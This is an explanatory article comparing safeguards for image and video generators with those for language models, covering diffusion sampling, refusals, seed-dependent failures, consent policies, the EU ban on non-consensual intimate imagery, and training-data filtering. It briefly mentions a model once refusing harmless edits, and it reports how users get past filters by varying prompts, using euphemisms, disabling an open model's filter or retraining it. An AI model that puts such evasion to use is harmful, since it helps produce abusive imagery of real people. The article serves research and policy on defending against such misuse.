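# Safeguards for generative models compared with those designed for large language models

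## How generators differ from language models, and where safeguards attach

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce new material, such as text, images, video, speech, or protein and DNA sequences. A large language model (LLM) produces text. "Generator" is a convenient name for a model that mainly produces images, video, sound or biological sequences. Safeguards are the measures developers take to try to keep either kind of system from producing harmful material. All the safeguards in a deployed product make up its safety stack.

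Most of these measures come from work on LLMs. Researchers filtered the training text, trained the models to decline dangerous requests, and used separate models to check inputs and outputs. Whether such a measure works on a generator depends first on how the generator makes its output.

### Text, one token at a time

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

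p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, called weights, so that it assigns high probability to the tokens that come next in real text. To answer a prompt, the system draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; at zero, the system always picks the most probable token. Engineers call such models autoregressive.

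Generating text token by token helps safeguard developers in two ways. First, a refusal is made of tokens, just as an answer is, so further training can make "I can't help with that" the likely continuation of a dangerous request. Second, the output is readable as the model produces it, so a person or a second model can read half an answer and stop the rest. Many recent LLMs also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a monitor more to read.

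### Images out of noise

*DTVI* (2026), a paper on a defence for image generators, describes diffusion as a dominant framework for turning text into images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a prompt.

Its training begins with the destruction of pictures. A program takes an image x₀ from the training set and adds a little Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) in each of T steps, until only noise remains. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of the field's safety problems, write one step as

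q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) = N(xₜ; √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁, βₜI)

Here βₜ is a number between 0 and 1, fixed beforehand, which sets how much noise enters at step t. Many small doses of Gaussian noise add up to one large dose, so the program can jump straight to any step:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The symbol ε is a single draw of noise. The factor ᾱₜ is the product of the (1 − β) values up to step t. It falls from nearly 1, when the image is intact, to nearly 0, when the image is gone.

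The network then learns to find the noise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out the loop: take an image, choose a step t at random, draw ε, mix the two as above, let the network estimate the noise in the mixture, and adjust the weights to make the error smaller. With c for the encoded caption of the image, the loss that training drives down is

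L = E‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε_θ is the network with its weights θ, and E is the average over images, captions, steps and draws of noise.

A separate model, the text encoder, turns the caption into lists of numbers called embeddings, which the image network takes as input. The network's cross-attention layers compute how relevant each part of the caption is to each region of the image, and mix in information accordingly. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image models, runs the whole process on a compressed version of the image, then uses a decoder to turn the result into pixels.

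To make a new picture, the system starts with an array of pure noise, the seed. The network estimates the noise in the array, a scheduling rule removes part of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner array goes back into the network for the next step. Most systems also use classifier-free guidance to strengthen the prompt's influence at each step. The same prompt with a different seed produces a different picture.

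The training loss measures how well the network identifies the noise in an image, regardless of whether the image shows a killing or a landscape. What the model can depict therefore depends on its training data. *DTVI* attributes the capacity to generate unsafe images to web-scale datasets, which inevitably contain harmful material.

Wei and colleagues list audio, 3D shapes, bioinformatics and time series among the uses of diffusion beyond images. Diffusion can also produce text. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) tests a safeguard on MDLM and LLaDA, two models that write by reversing a noising process. Conversely, next-token prediction suits DNA sequences because they are strings of letters. Someone who has to protect a model needs to know both how it generates its output and what kind of output it produces, because neither can be inferred from the other.

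### Image generation inside a language model

Until 2025, ChatGPT generated images by calling DALL·E 3, a separate model. In March of that year, OpenAI introduced 4o image generation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes DALL·E as a diffusion model and the newer system as an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation*, the company trained the new model on the joint distribution of online images and text, so it learned how images relate to language and to each other.

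How much the generator still relies on diffusion is uncertain. One of OpenAI's sample images shows a whiteboard diagram in which tokens pass through a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, and then a diffusion stage to become pixels. A commentator in the newsletter Interconnects similarly guessed that the language model produces a rough image patch by patch, from top left to bottom right, and that a diffusion model starts from that version instead of random noise. Both sources suggest a hybrid, but one is a joke and the other a guess, so neither confirms the design.

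ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, uses more language-model processing before it generates an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and tool use, so the system can search the web, turn a short prompt into a plan and produce several images from it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* gives the maximum as eight images and notes that Google's Nano Banana Pro has the same core capability. ChatGPT Images 2.0 also has a standard mode without the extended reasoning.

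Building an image generator on a multimodal language model, which handles both text and images, is not a safeguard by itself. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) tested five such generators and two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its Turbo variant, on five sets of unsafe prompts. On one set of long prompts, the diffusion models had average unsafe scores of 0.280 and 0.200, while the other five ranged from 0.300 (TokenFlow) to 0.613 (Janus Pro). The comparison cannot show that the language model causes the harm, because the seven models also differ in other ways, including their training data, and TokenFlow scored close to the diffusion models. Interconnects argues that a developer can govern behaviour more easily with one model in control, since content violations were hard to pin down when one model rewrote the prompt and another drew the picture, but the developer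 still has to use that control.

### What changes for safety

A pure diffusion model cannot refuse a prompt, because its sampler always runs through its steps and produces an image. Its training loss has no target for refusal, and the network cannot output text. A developer can retrain it to return a harmless scene for certain prompts, but it cannot explain why it did so. Refusals therefore have to come from a separate component. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes the usual safeguard as a text classifier or an image checker that blocks the whole output when it detects a threat. The paper argues that every block gives the user information, since an attacker can vary a prompt until it is no longer blocked. Its own system alters only the harmful regions and always returns an image.

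Refusal becomes possible again when a language model handles requests before they reach the generator. In the system OpenAI launched in March 2025, the chat model can decline to start the image tool because of the same refusal training it uses for text. For the thinking mode of Images 2.0, OpenAI trained the model to respond to adversarial requests with a safe picture, called a safe completion.

The intermediate states of a diffusion model also cannot serve as a record of reasoning. Halfway through, the system holds an array of numbers that is part picture and part noise. There are no sentences in it about what the user wants or whether to comply. An engineer can still forecast where the process is heading. Solving the mixing formula above for the clean image gives an estimate at any step:

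x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ) / √ᾱₜ

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) build a safeguard on this kind of forecast in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. During sampling, a safety function scores the expected final image, and the system shifts the prompt's embedding towards a safer result. The forecast averages all the pictures that might still emerge, so it is blurred in the early steps. It also never reveals intent.

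A thinking mode supplies readable text again, but only for the planning, so a monitor that reads only that text could miss a harmful image that follows a harmless plan. The difference also complicates testing. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that, to test the next version on its language-model questions about biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI instructed the model to draw an image containing a reasoning scratchpad and a final answer, then graded only the answer.

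A text-to-image model can produce different images from the same prompt, depending on the random seed. Zhang and colleagues define such a model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over images, and a safeguard has to hold for the whole distribution. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of training data and unsafe images, tested 256 prompts with 16 seeds each. For 57% of the prompts no image was unsafe, for 2% every image was, and for the remaining 40% the result depended on the seed. Across all prompts and seeds, 15.58% of images were unsafe. A tester who made one image per prompt would expect to flag about 16% of the prompts, although about 42% of them produced an unsafe image within 16 tries.

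Testing a prompt with 16 seeds can still miss failures. If a prompt fails with probability p on each seed, the chance of at least one failure in n images is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and n at 16, this is 56%, so nearly half of such prompts would appear safe. The same researchers also computed the average direction in which the text encoder's embeddings of unsafe prompts differ from those of safe ones, and removed it before generation. The unsafe rate was 16.82%, no lower than before. At least in that model, no single direction in the encoded prompt determines whether the image will be unsafe.

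LLMs have a milder form of this problem. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model switches between refusing and complying when the same prompt is run again, and found a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt. An LLM operator can make refusals more consistent by lowering the temperature and still have a useful product. The operator of an image generator could fix the seed, but then each prompt would always produce the same image, and users ask for variety. A thinking mode that returns up to eight images per request draws from the distribution up to eight times.

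Users can give an image generator images as well as words, and it can return an altered version of a photograph they supply. An LLM may also accept a photograph, but it responds with text. OpenAI listed this image-to-image transformation first among the capabilities of 4o image generation that create new risks, and warned that without controls the system could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them. At launch, the company did not allow edits to uploaded images of photorealistic children.

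An image and a prompt that are harmless separately may be harmful together. A holiday photograph is innocent, and so is an instruction to change a cartoon figure's clothes, but applying that instruction to the person in the photograph may not be. A safeguard needs both inputs to identify who is being edited and how, so the safety stack of Images 2.5 analyses input images and prompts together. Users also have more ways to supply images. Images 2.5 added sketches drawn in the chat and comments placed directly on a picture, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*. The November 2026 version can retain reference images so that users need not upload them each time, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026).

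### Where a safeguard can attach

A developer can intervene at seven places, from the collection of training data to the file that leaves the system. The Images 2.5 card describes safeguards at most of them. OpenAI filters the training data using safety classifiers, among other tools. An LLM-based check refuses some requests before they reach the image model. A multimodal reasoning model then examines the input text and images, and examines the finished picture before the user sees it. Reviewers and automated systems look for patterns of biological misuse over time, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved. The pictures carry provenance information, which shows where a file came from, in metadata and an invisible watermark.

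The card does not describe any intervention in sampling itself. Researchers have done much work on interventions in the sampling and weights of diffusion models, partly because these models may run without any chat model or product around them.

| Place | Usual safeguard on an LLM | Counterpart on an image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filter out documents with dangerous content | Filter out unsafe images and their captions |
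| Weights | Train the model to refuse; unlearn hazardous knowledge | Erase a concept so that the model no longer depicts it |
| Sampling | Steer token probabilities or internal activations as the answer forms | Steer the prompt's embedding or the denoising steps |
| Prompt check | Classify the user's message | Classify the prompt together with any uploaded image |
| Output check | Classify the answer, often while it is still appearing | Classify the finished image |
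| Account monitoring | Review conversations over time and suspend abusers | Review prompts, uploads and images over time and suspend abusers |
| Marking of outputs | Hide a statistical pattern in the choice of words | Attach signed metadata and hide a watermark in the pixels |

A developer that serves its model only through its own website or programming interface controls all seven places in the table. Once it publishes the weights, whoever downloads them decides how to run sampling and whether to apply any checks or marks, so the developer's influence is limited to the training data and the weights.

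## Deciding what the safeguards must prevent

A developer has to decide which outputs to forbid before it can choose among the safeguards in the table above. Most of the rules for an LLM describe the text itself, while many of the rules for a generator of images, video or voices concern people. Whether an output breaks a rule of the second kind can depend on facts that the file doesn't contain.

### Harm in the content and harm from context

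Some outputs are harmful because of what they contain. Working instructions for a weapon are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and an expert can recognise them from the text alone. A reviewer can likewise judge a picture of extreme gore almost entirely from the picture itself. A DNA sequence that encodes a toxin is also harmful because of its content, although the reviewer needs software to recognise it.

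To judge whether other outputs are harmful, a reviewer would have to know the circumstances, such as whether the person shown is real, whether they consented, how old they are, who owns the character, or whether viewers will mistake the result for a genuine recording. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers a generator of video with sound, similarly distinguishes some kinds of misuse that the company's model and filters deal with from others that are "more contextual" and require additional information.

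The table below shows how a typical usage policy might judge a photorealistic picture of a woman standing on a beach in a swimsuit. The picture is identical in every case, and only the facts around it change.

| Facts outside the picture | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| The woman does not exist, and a shop wants the picture for its catalogue | Acceptable |
| She is real and made the picture from her own photograph | Acceptable |
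| She is real, and a colleague made it from her staff portrait without asking | Violation, because she did not agree to this use of her likeness |
| She looks adult but is 15, and a stranger made it from her school portrait | More serious violation, because it may sexualise a child |
| She is the heroine of a video game | Acceptable for the studio, possible infringement for others |
| She is a minister, and an opponent posts it as proof that she was on holiday during a flood | Violation, because viewers will be deceived |

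A classifier that receives only the picture must give the same answer for every row. Suppose that users generate 1,000 pictures that look like this one, 100 of them without the consent of the person shown. The classifier can either block them all, including the 900 legitimate ones, or allow them all, including the 100 violations. Better training cannot solve this, because the picture doesn't show whether the person consented.

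Real requests usually contain more clues. When a user asks to undress a colleague, the problem is explicit, and a system that reads the prompt together with the uploaded photograph can act on it. But if someone uploads a woman's portrait and types "at the beach, in a swimsuit", the prompt doesn't include her name or show whether she agreed.

Policies for text tend to sort requests by topic, such as weapons, self-harm or hate. Context matters for text as well, since an LLM can defame someone or disclose private facts. However, a realistic picture of a colleague in a swimsuit looks like evidence that she posed for a photograph, while a written description does not. A user who wants text about her also has to name or describe her, which gives a filter something to check, whereas a photograph identifies her without any words.

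Topic rules can also block harmless requests. OpenAI's head of model behaviour gave examples in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay from the week the company launched 4o image generation in March 2025. The model had previously refused to make a person in a picture look heavier, or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that these features were offensive. The essay also notes that swastikas appear in educational material, so a system may need context to judge even a symbol that a classifier can easily recognise. OpenAI's stated aim was to replace blanket refusals in sensitive areas with a more precise focus on preventing real-world harm. That aim is reasonable, but it requires the system to know more about the world outside the picture.

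Privacy regulators have focused on the same kind of harm. Biometric Update reports that a joint statement representing 61 authorities lists non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), defamatory depictions and other harmful content featuring real people.

### Permission as a safeguard

When a developer cannot tell from the output alone whether it should be allowed, the developer can ban all outputs of that kind, obtain the missing fact, or release the output and respond to complaints. OpenAI combined these approaches when it launched Sora 2 in September 2025.

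OpenAI let users give explicit consent to the use of their likeness, and control that use, through a feature called cameo. It blocked videos of real people who had not opted in. LLMs have little equivalent to this, since a chatbot does not normally need someone's permission to write about them.

The launch limits forbade whole groups of outputs. Users could not generate public figures from a text prompt or turn one video into another. OpenAI also restricted all video uploads and uploads of images that showed a photorealistic person. Such limits block a woman who wants to animate her own holiday photograph as well as someone who wants to harass her. However, they require less information. Software can often detect a realistic person in a photograph, but it has much more difficulty establishing whether that person agreed to the upload.

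Consent to appear in a video does not cover everything a user might show the person doing. For videos with real people, OpenAI therefore added classifiers against non-consensual nudity or racy output, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud. When a classifier detected a possible minor in an upload, including a cameo, the company applied stricter thresholds to later videos made from that upload. Because this relies on apparent age, an adult who looks young may face the stricter thresholds and a teenager who looks older may avoid them.

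Deceptive videos were harder to handle in advance. According to the system card, classifiers cannot easily detect some of them because the deception depends on context. OpenAI relied on provenance measures to reduce that risk further, and on user reports and human review to find patterns of misuse. OpenAI also cautions in the card that specific measures may change.

Six months earlier, OpenAI had chosen the opposite default for public figures in 4o image generation. Anyone the model could depict could join an opt-out list. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* explains that the company did not want to decide who was important enough for special protection. An opt-out leaves more room for satire and news, whose subjects might never agree to appear. It also places the burden on the people depicted, who have to learn that the list exists before they can join it. European law now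 requires explicit consent for intimate images, which rules out an opt-out default for them.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists prohibited practices in Article 5. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added two more, points (ba) and (bb), which have applied since 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the provisions.

Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows the person in sexually explicit activities. Nobody may offer or use an AI system to generate or manipulate such material without the person's consent. The consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must apply to that particular generation or manipulation. General permission to use someone's face in videos would therefore not cover a nude picture.

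Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and applies regardless of consent. The only exception is a "without right" defence under national law. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) explains that member states can provide this defence for conduct with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. A company that wants to test its CSAM safeguards cannot assume that its tests qualify.

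Most versions of the swimsuit picture fall outside the ban, because a swimsuit normally covers the intimate parts. Article 5(1b) also excludes edits that do not increase the exposure of those parts or change the nature of a sexual act. The colleague's picture could still violate a developer's own policy or another law. A developer that forbids only what Article 5 forbids would not protect the colleague in that case.

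Earlier EU rules mainly dealt with distribution. Seck and Maier point out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026) that the Digital Services Act can address these images only when someone shares them on an online platform. They also quote an offence, from a directive that takes effect in 2027, that applies only if the maker makes the material public. Their article appeared after users of Grok, X's chatbot, had created large numbers of sexualised images of women and girls. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue (*Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026) that he wanted to tackle the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

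For providers, who put AI systems on the market, Article 5(1a) limits the ban to two situations:

1. The provider intends the system to generate or manipulate the forbidden material.
2. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

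The second situation applies to a general image generator, whose provider can comply by adding adequate safeguards, while the provider of a purpose-built undressing app cannot. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the vote, does not make this distinction clear when it says that providers may not sell such systems "unless they come with adequate technical safeguards".

Adequate safeguards must reliably prevent the material, and the provider must account for foreseeable misuse, such as someone uploading a classmate's portrait or replacing a blocked word with a euphemism. A sentence in the terms of service is unlikely to be enough, since the provision calls for technical measures as well as other safeguards.

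The safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report. A generator could pass every test before launch and still fall under the ban later if users report a prompt that defeats its filters and the provider does nothing. The provider therefore needs a channel for reports, staff who can reproduce a failure, and a way to check that the repair works.

Deployers, who use AI systems that others provide, break the rule only when they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish digital-rights blog, Alexandersson (2026) interprets the ban as also binding private individuals. That interpretation may be wrong, because the 2024 Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

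The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower figure applies. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000, and a large company with a turnover of €1 billion would face up to €70 million. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. According to The Brussels Times (2026), people and organisations can also complain to these authorities or go directly to court.

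### What counts as adequate

Article 5(1a) does not specify a failure rate, a set of test prompts or the number of attempts a safeguard must withstand. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards, but measures of either type could work well or badly.

The standard is particularly hard to apply to image generators, because the result of a prompt can depend on the seed. If a prompt gets past all the safeguards once in 100 attempts, a short test will probably miss the failure, but a persistent user may still obtain a forbidden picture. The provision does not specify whether this outcome is "reproducible", or whether a safeguard with that failure rate "reliably" prevents it.

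The European Commission published draft guidelines on the two bans on the day they took effect, and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) describes the draft as a supplement to the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices. The Commission states that the existing guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Unless the supplement has a different status, a provider that follows it will have a good argument that it complies with the bans, but no guarantee.

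In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue for a flexible standard because nobody can guarantee that users will not get around a safeguard. They wanted the law to require reasonable measures that providers would regularly review and test, and to exempt systems whose safeguards users can bypass only with considerable effort. The final wording largely follows this approach. It does not demand perfection, which would be impossible, but a small provider has to guess how much effort is enough.

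Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue that the ban should at least force large companies to think more about protective measures. This modest claim does not depend on a precise threshold. Authorities may struggle to enforce even a precise rule against services hosted outside the EU.

Until the guidelines are final and courts have decided some cases, a provider's best protection is probably a written record of which misuse it expected, which safeguards it chose, how many prompts and seeds it tested, how often the safeguards failed, and how quickly it fixed the failures users reported.

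### Liability for open models

The AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source AI, but Alexandersson points out that the practices banned in Article 5 are not exempt. Someone who modifies an open model and offers the result as a finished undressing tool can therefore fall under the ban. His example is a developer who adapts Stable Diffusion or Flux through further training or with a LoRA, a small add-on that changes what a model produces. He finds it less clear that the ban covers people who distribute only the weights, because Article 5 refers to AI systems and weights are one component of a system.

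Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported a ban in April 2026, before legislators had settled the text. But they feared that a broad version would endanger open-source development by making the original developer liable for whatever others did with its model. They proposed that a third party that builds an application on a model and removes its safeguards should be liable, and that Article 5 should apply to the new system.

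The final text partly addresses this concern, because a general-purpose system falls under the ban only if it can produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification". But it is unclear which modifications count as significant. Retraining a model on thousands of new images presumably would. But some open image generators come with a separate safety filter that a user can disable by changing a line of code. If regulators consider that change insignificant, a publisher that relied on the filter alone would have little protection, while one whose model weights cannot readily produce the material would be in a stronger position.

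Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, by contrast, want the EU to apply the ban to the misuse of open-weight models and to gateway sites, which link to AI generation tools from pages about a named person. They searched 200 websites associated with deepfake pornography, leaked images and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that 50 members, 46 of them women, were "depicted in or associated with" such pornography.

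That total includes search results for pages whose content may have disappeared or never existed. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, and found 22 members on gateway sites. The problem is still serious, but a search for names cannot show which models produced the pictures. The audit therefore supports action against websites and search results more directly than it supports liability for people who publish model weights.

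## Filtering the training data

Before training begins, a developer can remove unwanted items from the training data to limit what the model learns. The effect lasts after the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can extract material from a model that was never trained on it. Someone who downloads the model can still train it on that material, so the value of a filter depends partly on how difficult that training is.

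### Scores and thresholds

Most filters rely on a classifier that scores how likely each document or image is to be harmful. The developer chooses a threshold and discards everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also discards more harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed items that are harmful.

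The numbers in the following example are invented. A developer has 1,000,000 images, of which 10,000 are sexually explicit.

| Threshold | Explicit images removed | Explicit images left | Harmless images removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 | 92% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 9,800 | 200 | 50,000 | 98% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 removes another 600 explicit images and another 40,000 harmless ones. Precision falls so quickly because harmless images outnumber explicit ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate means losing many of them. In a dataset of a billion images with the same proportions, the lowest threshold would still leave 200,000 explicit images.

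OpenAI favoured recall when filtering the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. It explained in a 2022 post that a developer can teach a model something new later with more data, but making a model forget something is much harder. The company's filters for violent and sexual images removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate its policy.

### Removing biology text from language models

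The most detailed test on LLMs is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they removed text about dual-use biology, which can serve medicine as well as weapons, from the training data. For safety, they tested the models' knowledge of fairly harmless facts that are closely related to biological threats.

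The filter had two stages. The first used a list of 6,178 technical terms that an LLM had extracted from research papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training set, stayed in without further review. The list caught about 98% of the target documents in two test sets, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on target. In the second stage, a small classifier could re-examine the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training set. The two stages removed about 5% of the documents in the final phase of training with a threshold of 0.0105, and about 2% with a threshold of 0.5. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

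The table compares an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. Every question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. In the harder version of the biology test, the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them.

| Training data | Biology, options visible | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
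| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, and filtering barely reduced their general ability. However, the models were small, and even the unfiltered one knew little about the target material.

The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after training have typically failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the material for the whole run. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect finding good training material to be the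 greater obstacle for an attacker, since the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

Removing individual tokens from the training data may work even better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about 1/30. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

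Short fragments matter because models can learn from them. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early LLM, picked up basic French from stray French phrases in English documents. The image filters described below keep or discard whole pictures, so they resemble the coarser method of filtering whole documents.

Filtering has worked less well against offensive language and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies, which don't depend on any particular fact. Medical knowledge fits this pattern, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones. A model can learn what a human body looks like from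 many ordinary pictures, so this knowledge is arguably harder to remove than a laboratory technique.

### Filtered pictures and missing women

To check its filters for DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and less violent images when prompted for such content. But filtering also changed who appeared in ordinary pictures. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced images of almost only men.

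The cause was visible in the captions, where filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also have been biased.

The company corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Doubling the training loss of each dog picture gives the two animals equal influence again.

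For real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and computed the weight

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The classifier must not be too accurate, because every remaining image has passed the filter. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give all of them the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple classifier that recognised only broad categories. The weights reduced the changes for "woman" and "man" to about 1% each.

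Weighting restores proportions but not the variety of the discarded pictures. OpenAI made the filters less selective for its next model, DALL·E 3. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this gave the company more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. A looser filter also admits more sexual imagery, so the system depended more on other safeguards, including refusals by ChatGPT.

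Filters designed for quality could have similar side effects. LAION and DataComp, two projects that publish image datasets, used a model called CLIP to select images and captions. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), nobody had previously measured exactly how this step changes the demographic make-up of the data.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 also filtered out sexual images by excluding pictures with a high "not safe for work" score. But *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers later got the models to generate explicit content.

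### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Stable Diffusion's developers trained its first versions on LAION-5B, a public index of links to about 5.8 billion images and their captions (Fortune, 2023). David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the index for known child sexual abuse images and published the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). He used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft technology that finds pictures similar to an existing one, according to a second Fortune article (2023).

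The search found more than 3,200 suspected images, and over 1,000 of them turned out to be CSAM, according to DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023). The true number was probably higher. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes that the team examined only a subset of the files, and a search for similar pictures cannot find abuse images that nobody has catalogued.

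Even 3,200 images would be only about one in every 1.8 million in the dataset. The Stanford group nevertheless thought the images had probably influenced what generators could produce, and pointed out that the dataset harmed some victims again by including images of them repeatedly.

LAION withdrew its datasets and later published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed, including 1,008 from the Stanford report, according to 404 Media. This helps developers who train new models on the cleaned index, but it does not change models already trained on the old one.

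### Harmless concepts in harmful combinations

A developer must remove illegal images from its training data, but an image generator can produce such images even if it was never trained on one, because it can combine concepts it learned separately. For example, a model trained only on separate pictures of penguins and buses can draw a penguin driving a bus. Similarly, a model that has learned what children look like and what adult sexual content looks like may be able to combine the two.

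Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations. A more drastic filter would remove all pictures of people. GLIDE describes a model that was trained without them and could not be made to generate any, but few customers would want an image generator with that limitation.

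Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing only the pictures of children would be enough. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in image datasets. The best found 93.9% of the pictures with children, but it also flagged 35% of those without. It combined an image model with a keyword search of captions, which can match "brat" inside "celebration". On a dataset of 34 million images, the chosen filter would have missed an estimated 519,000 pictures of children.

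The team then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, as a stand-in for the forbidden one. Human raters judged the results.

An attacker using ordinary prompts needed 12 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success against the filtered model trained on the smaller dataset, and 9 against the one trained on the larger. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of slightly more than one in five per prompt. Filtering did make raters less confident that the pictures showed a child wearing glasses, and it raised the average apparent age of the children from about 7 to about 15. But a 15-year-old is still a child under both the researchers' definition and the US law they cite.

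Further training on pictures of children removed nearly all the remaining protection. To test whether a perfect filter would be safer, the researchers used a cartoon creature that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. Prompts alone never produced it. After further training on pictures of the creature, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses, a combination the model had to make itself.

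Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters for images of children offer limited protection for closed models and none for open ones. This is almost the reverse of the result for biology text, where filtering was most valuable for open models. One likely reason is that ordinary pictures of children are easier to replace than expert text about biological threats. Some developers of genome models also leave out viral sequences, which likewise take some expertise to replace.

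The experiment used much smaller models than commercial ones, although the researchers expect larger datasets to make the forbidden combination easier to produce. Glasses also remained common in the data, so the study did not test the effect of making both parts of the combination rarer. A developer could do this by filtering out sexual images as well as images of children.

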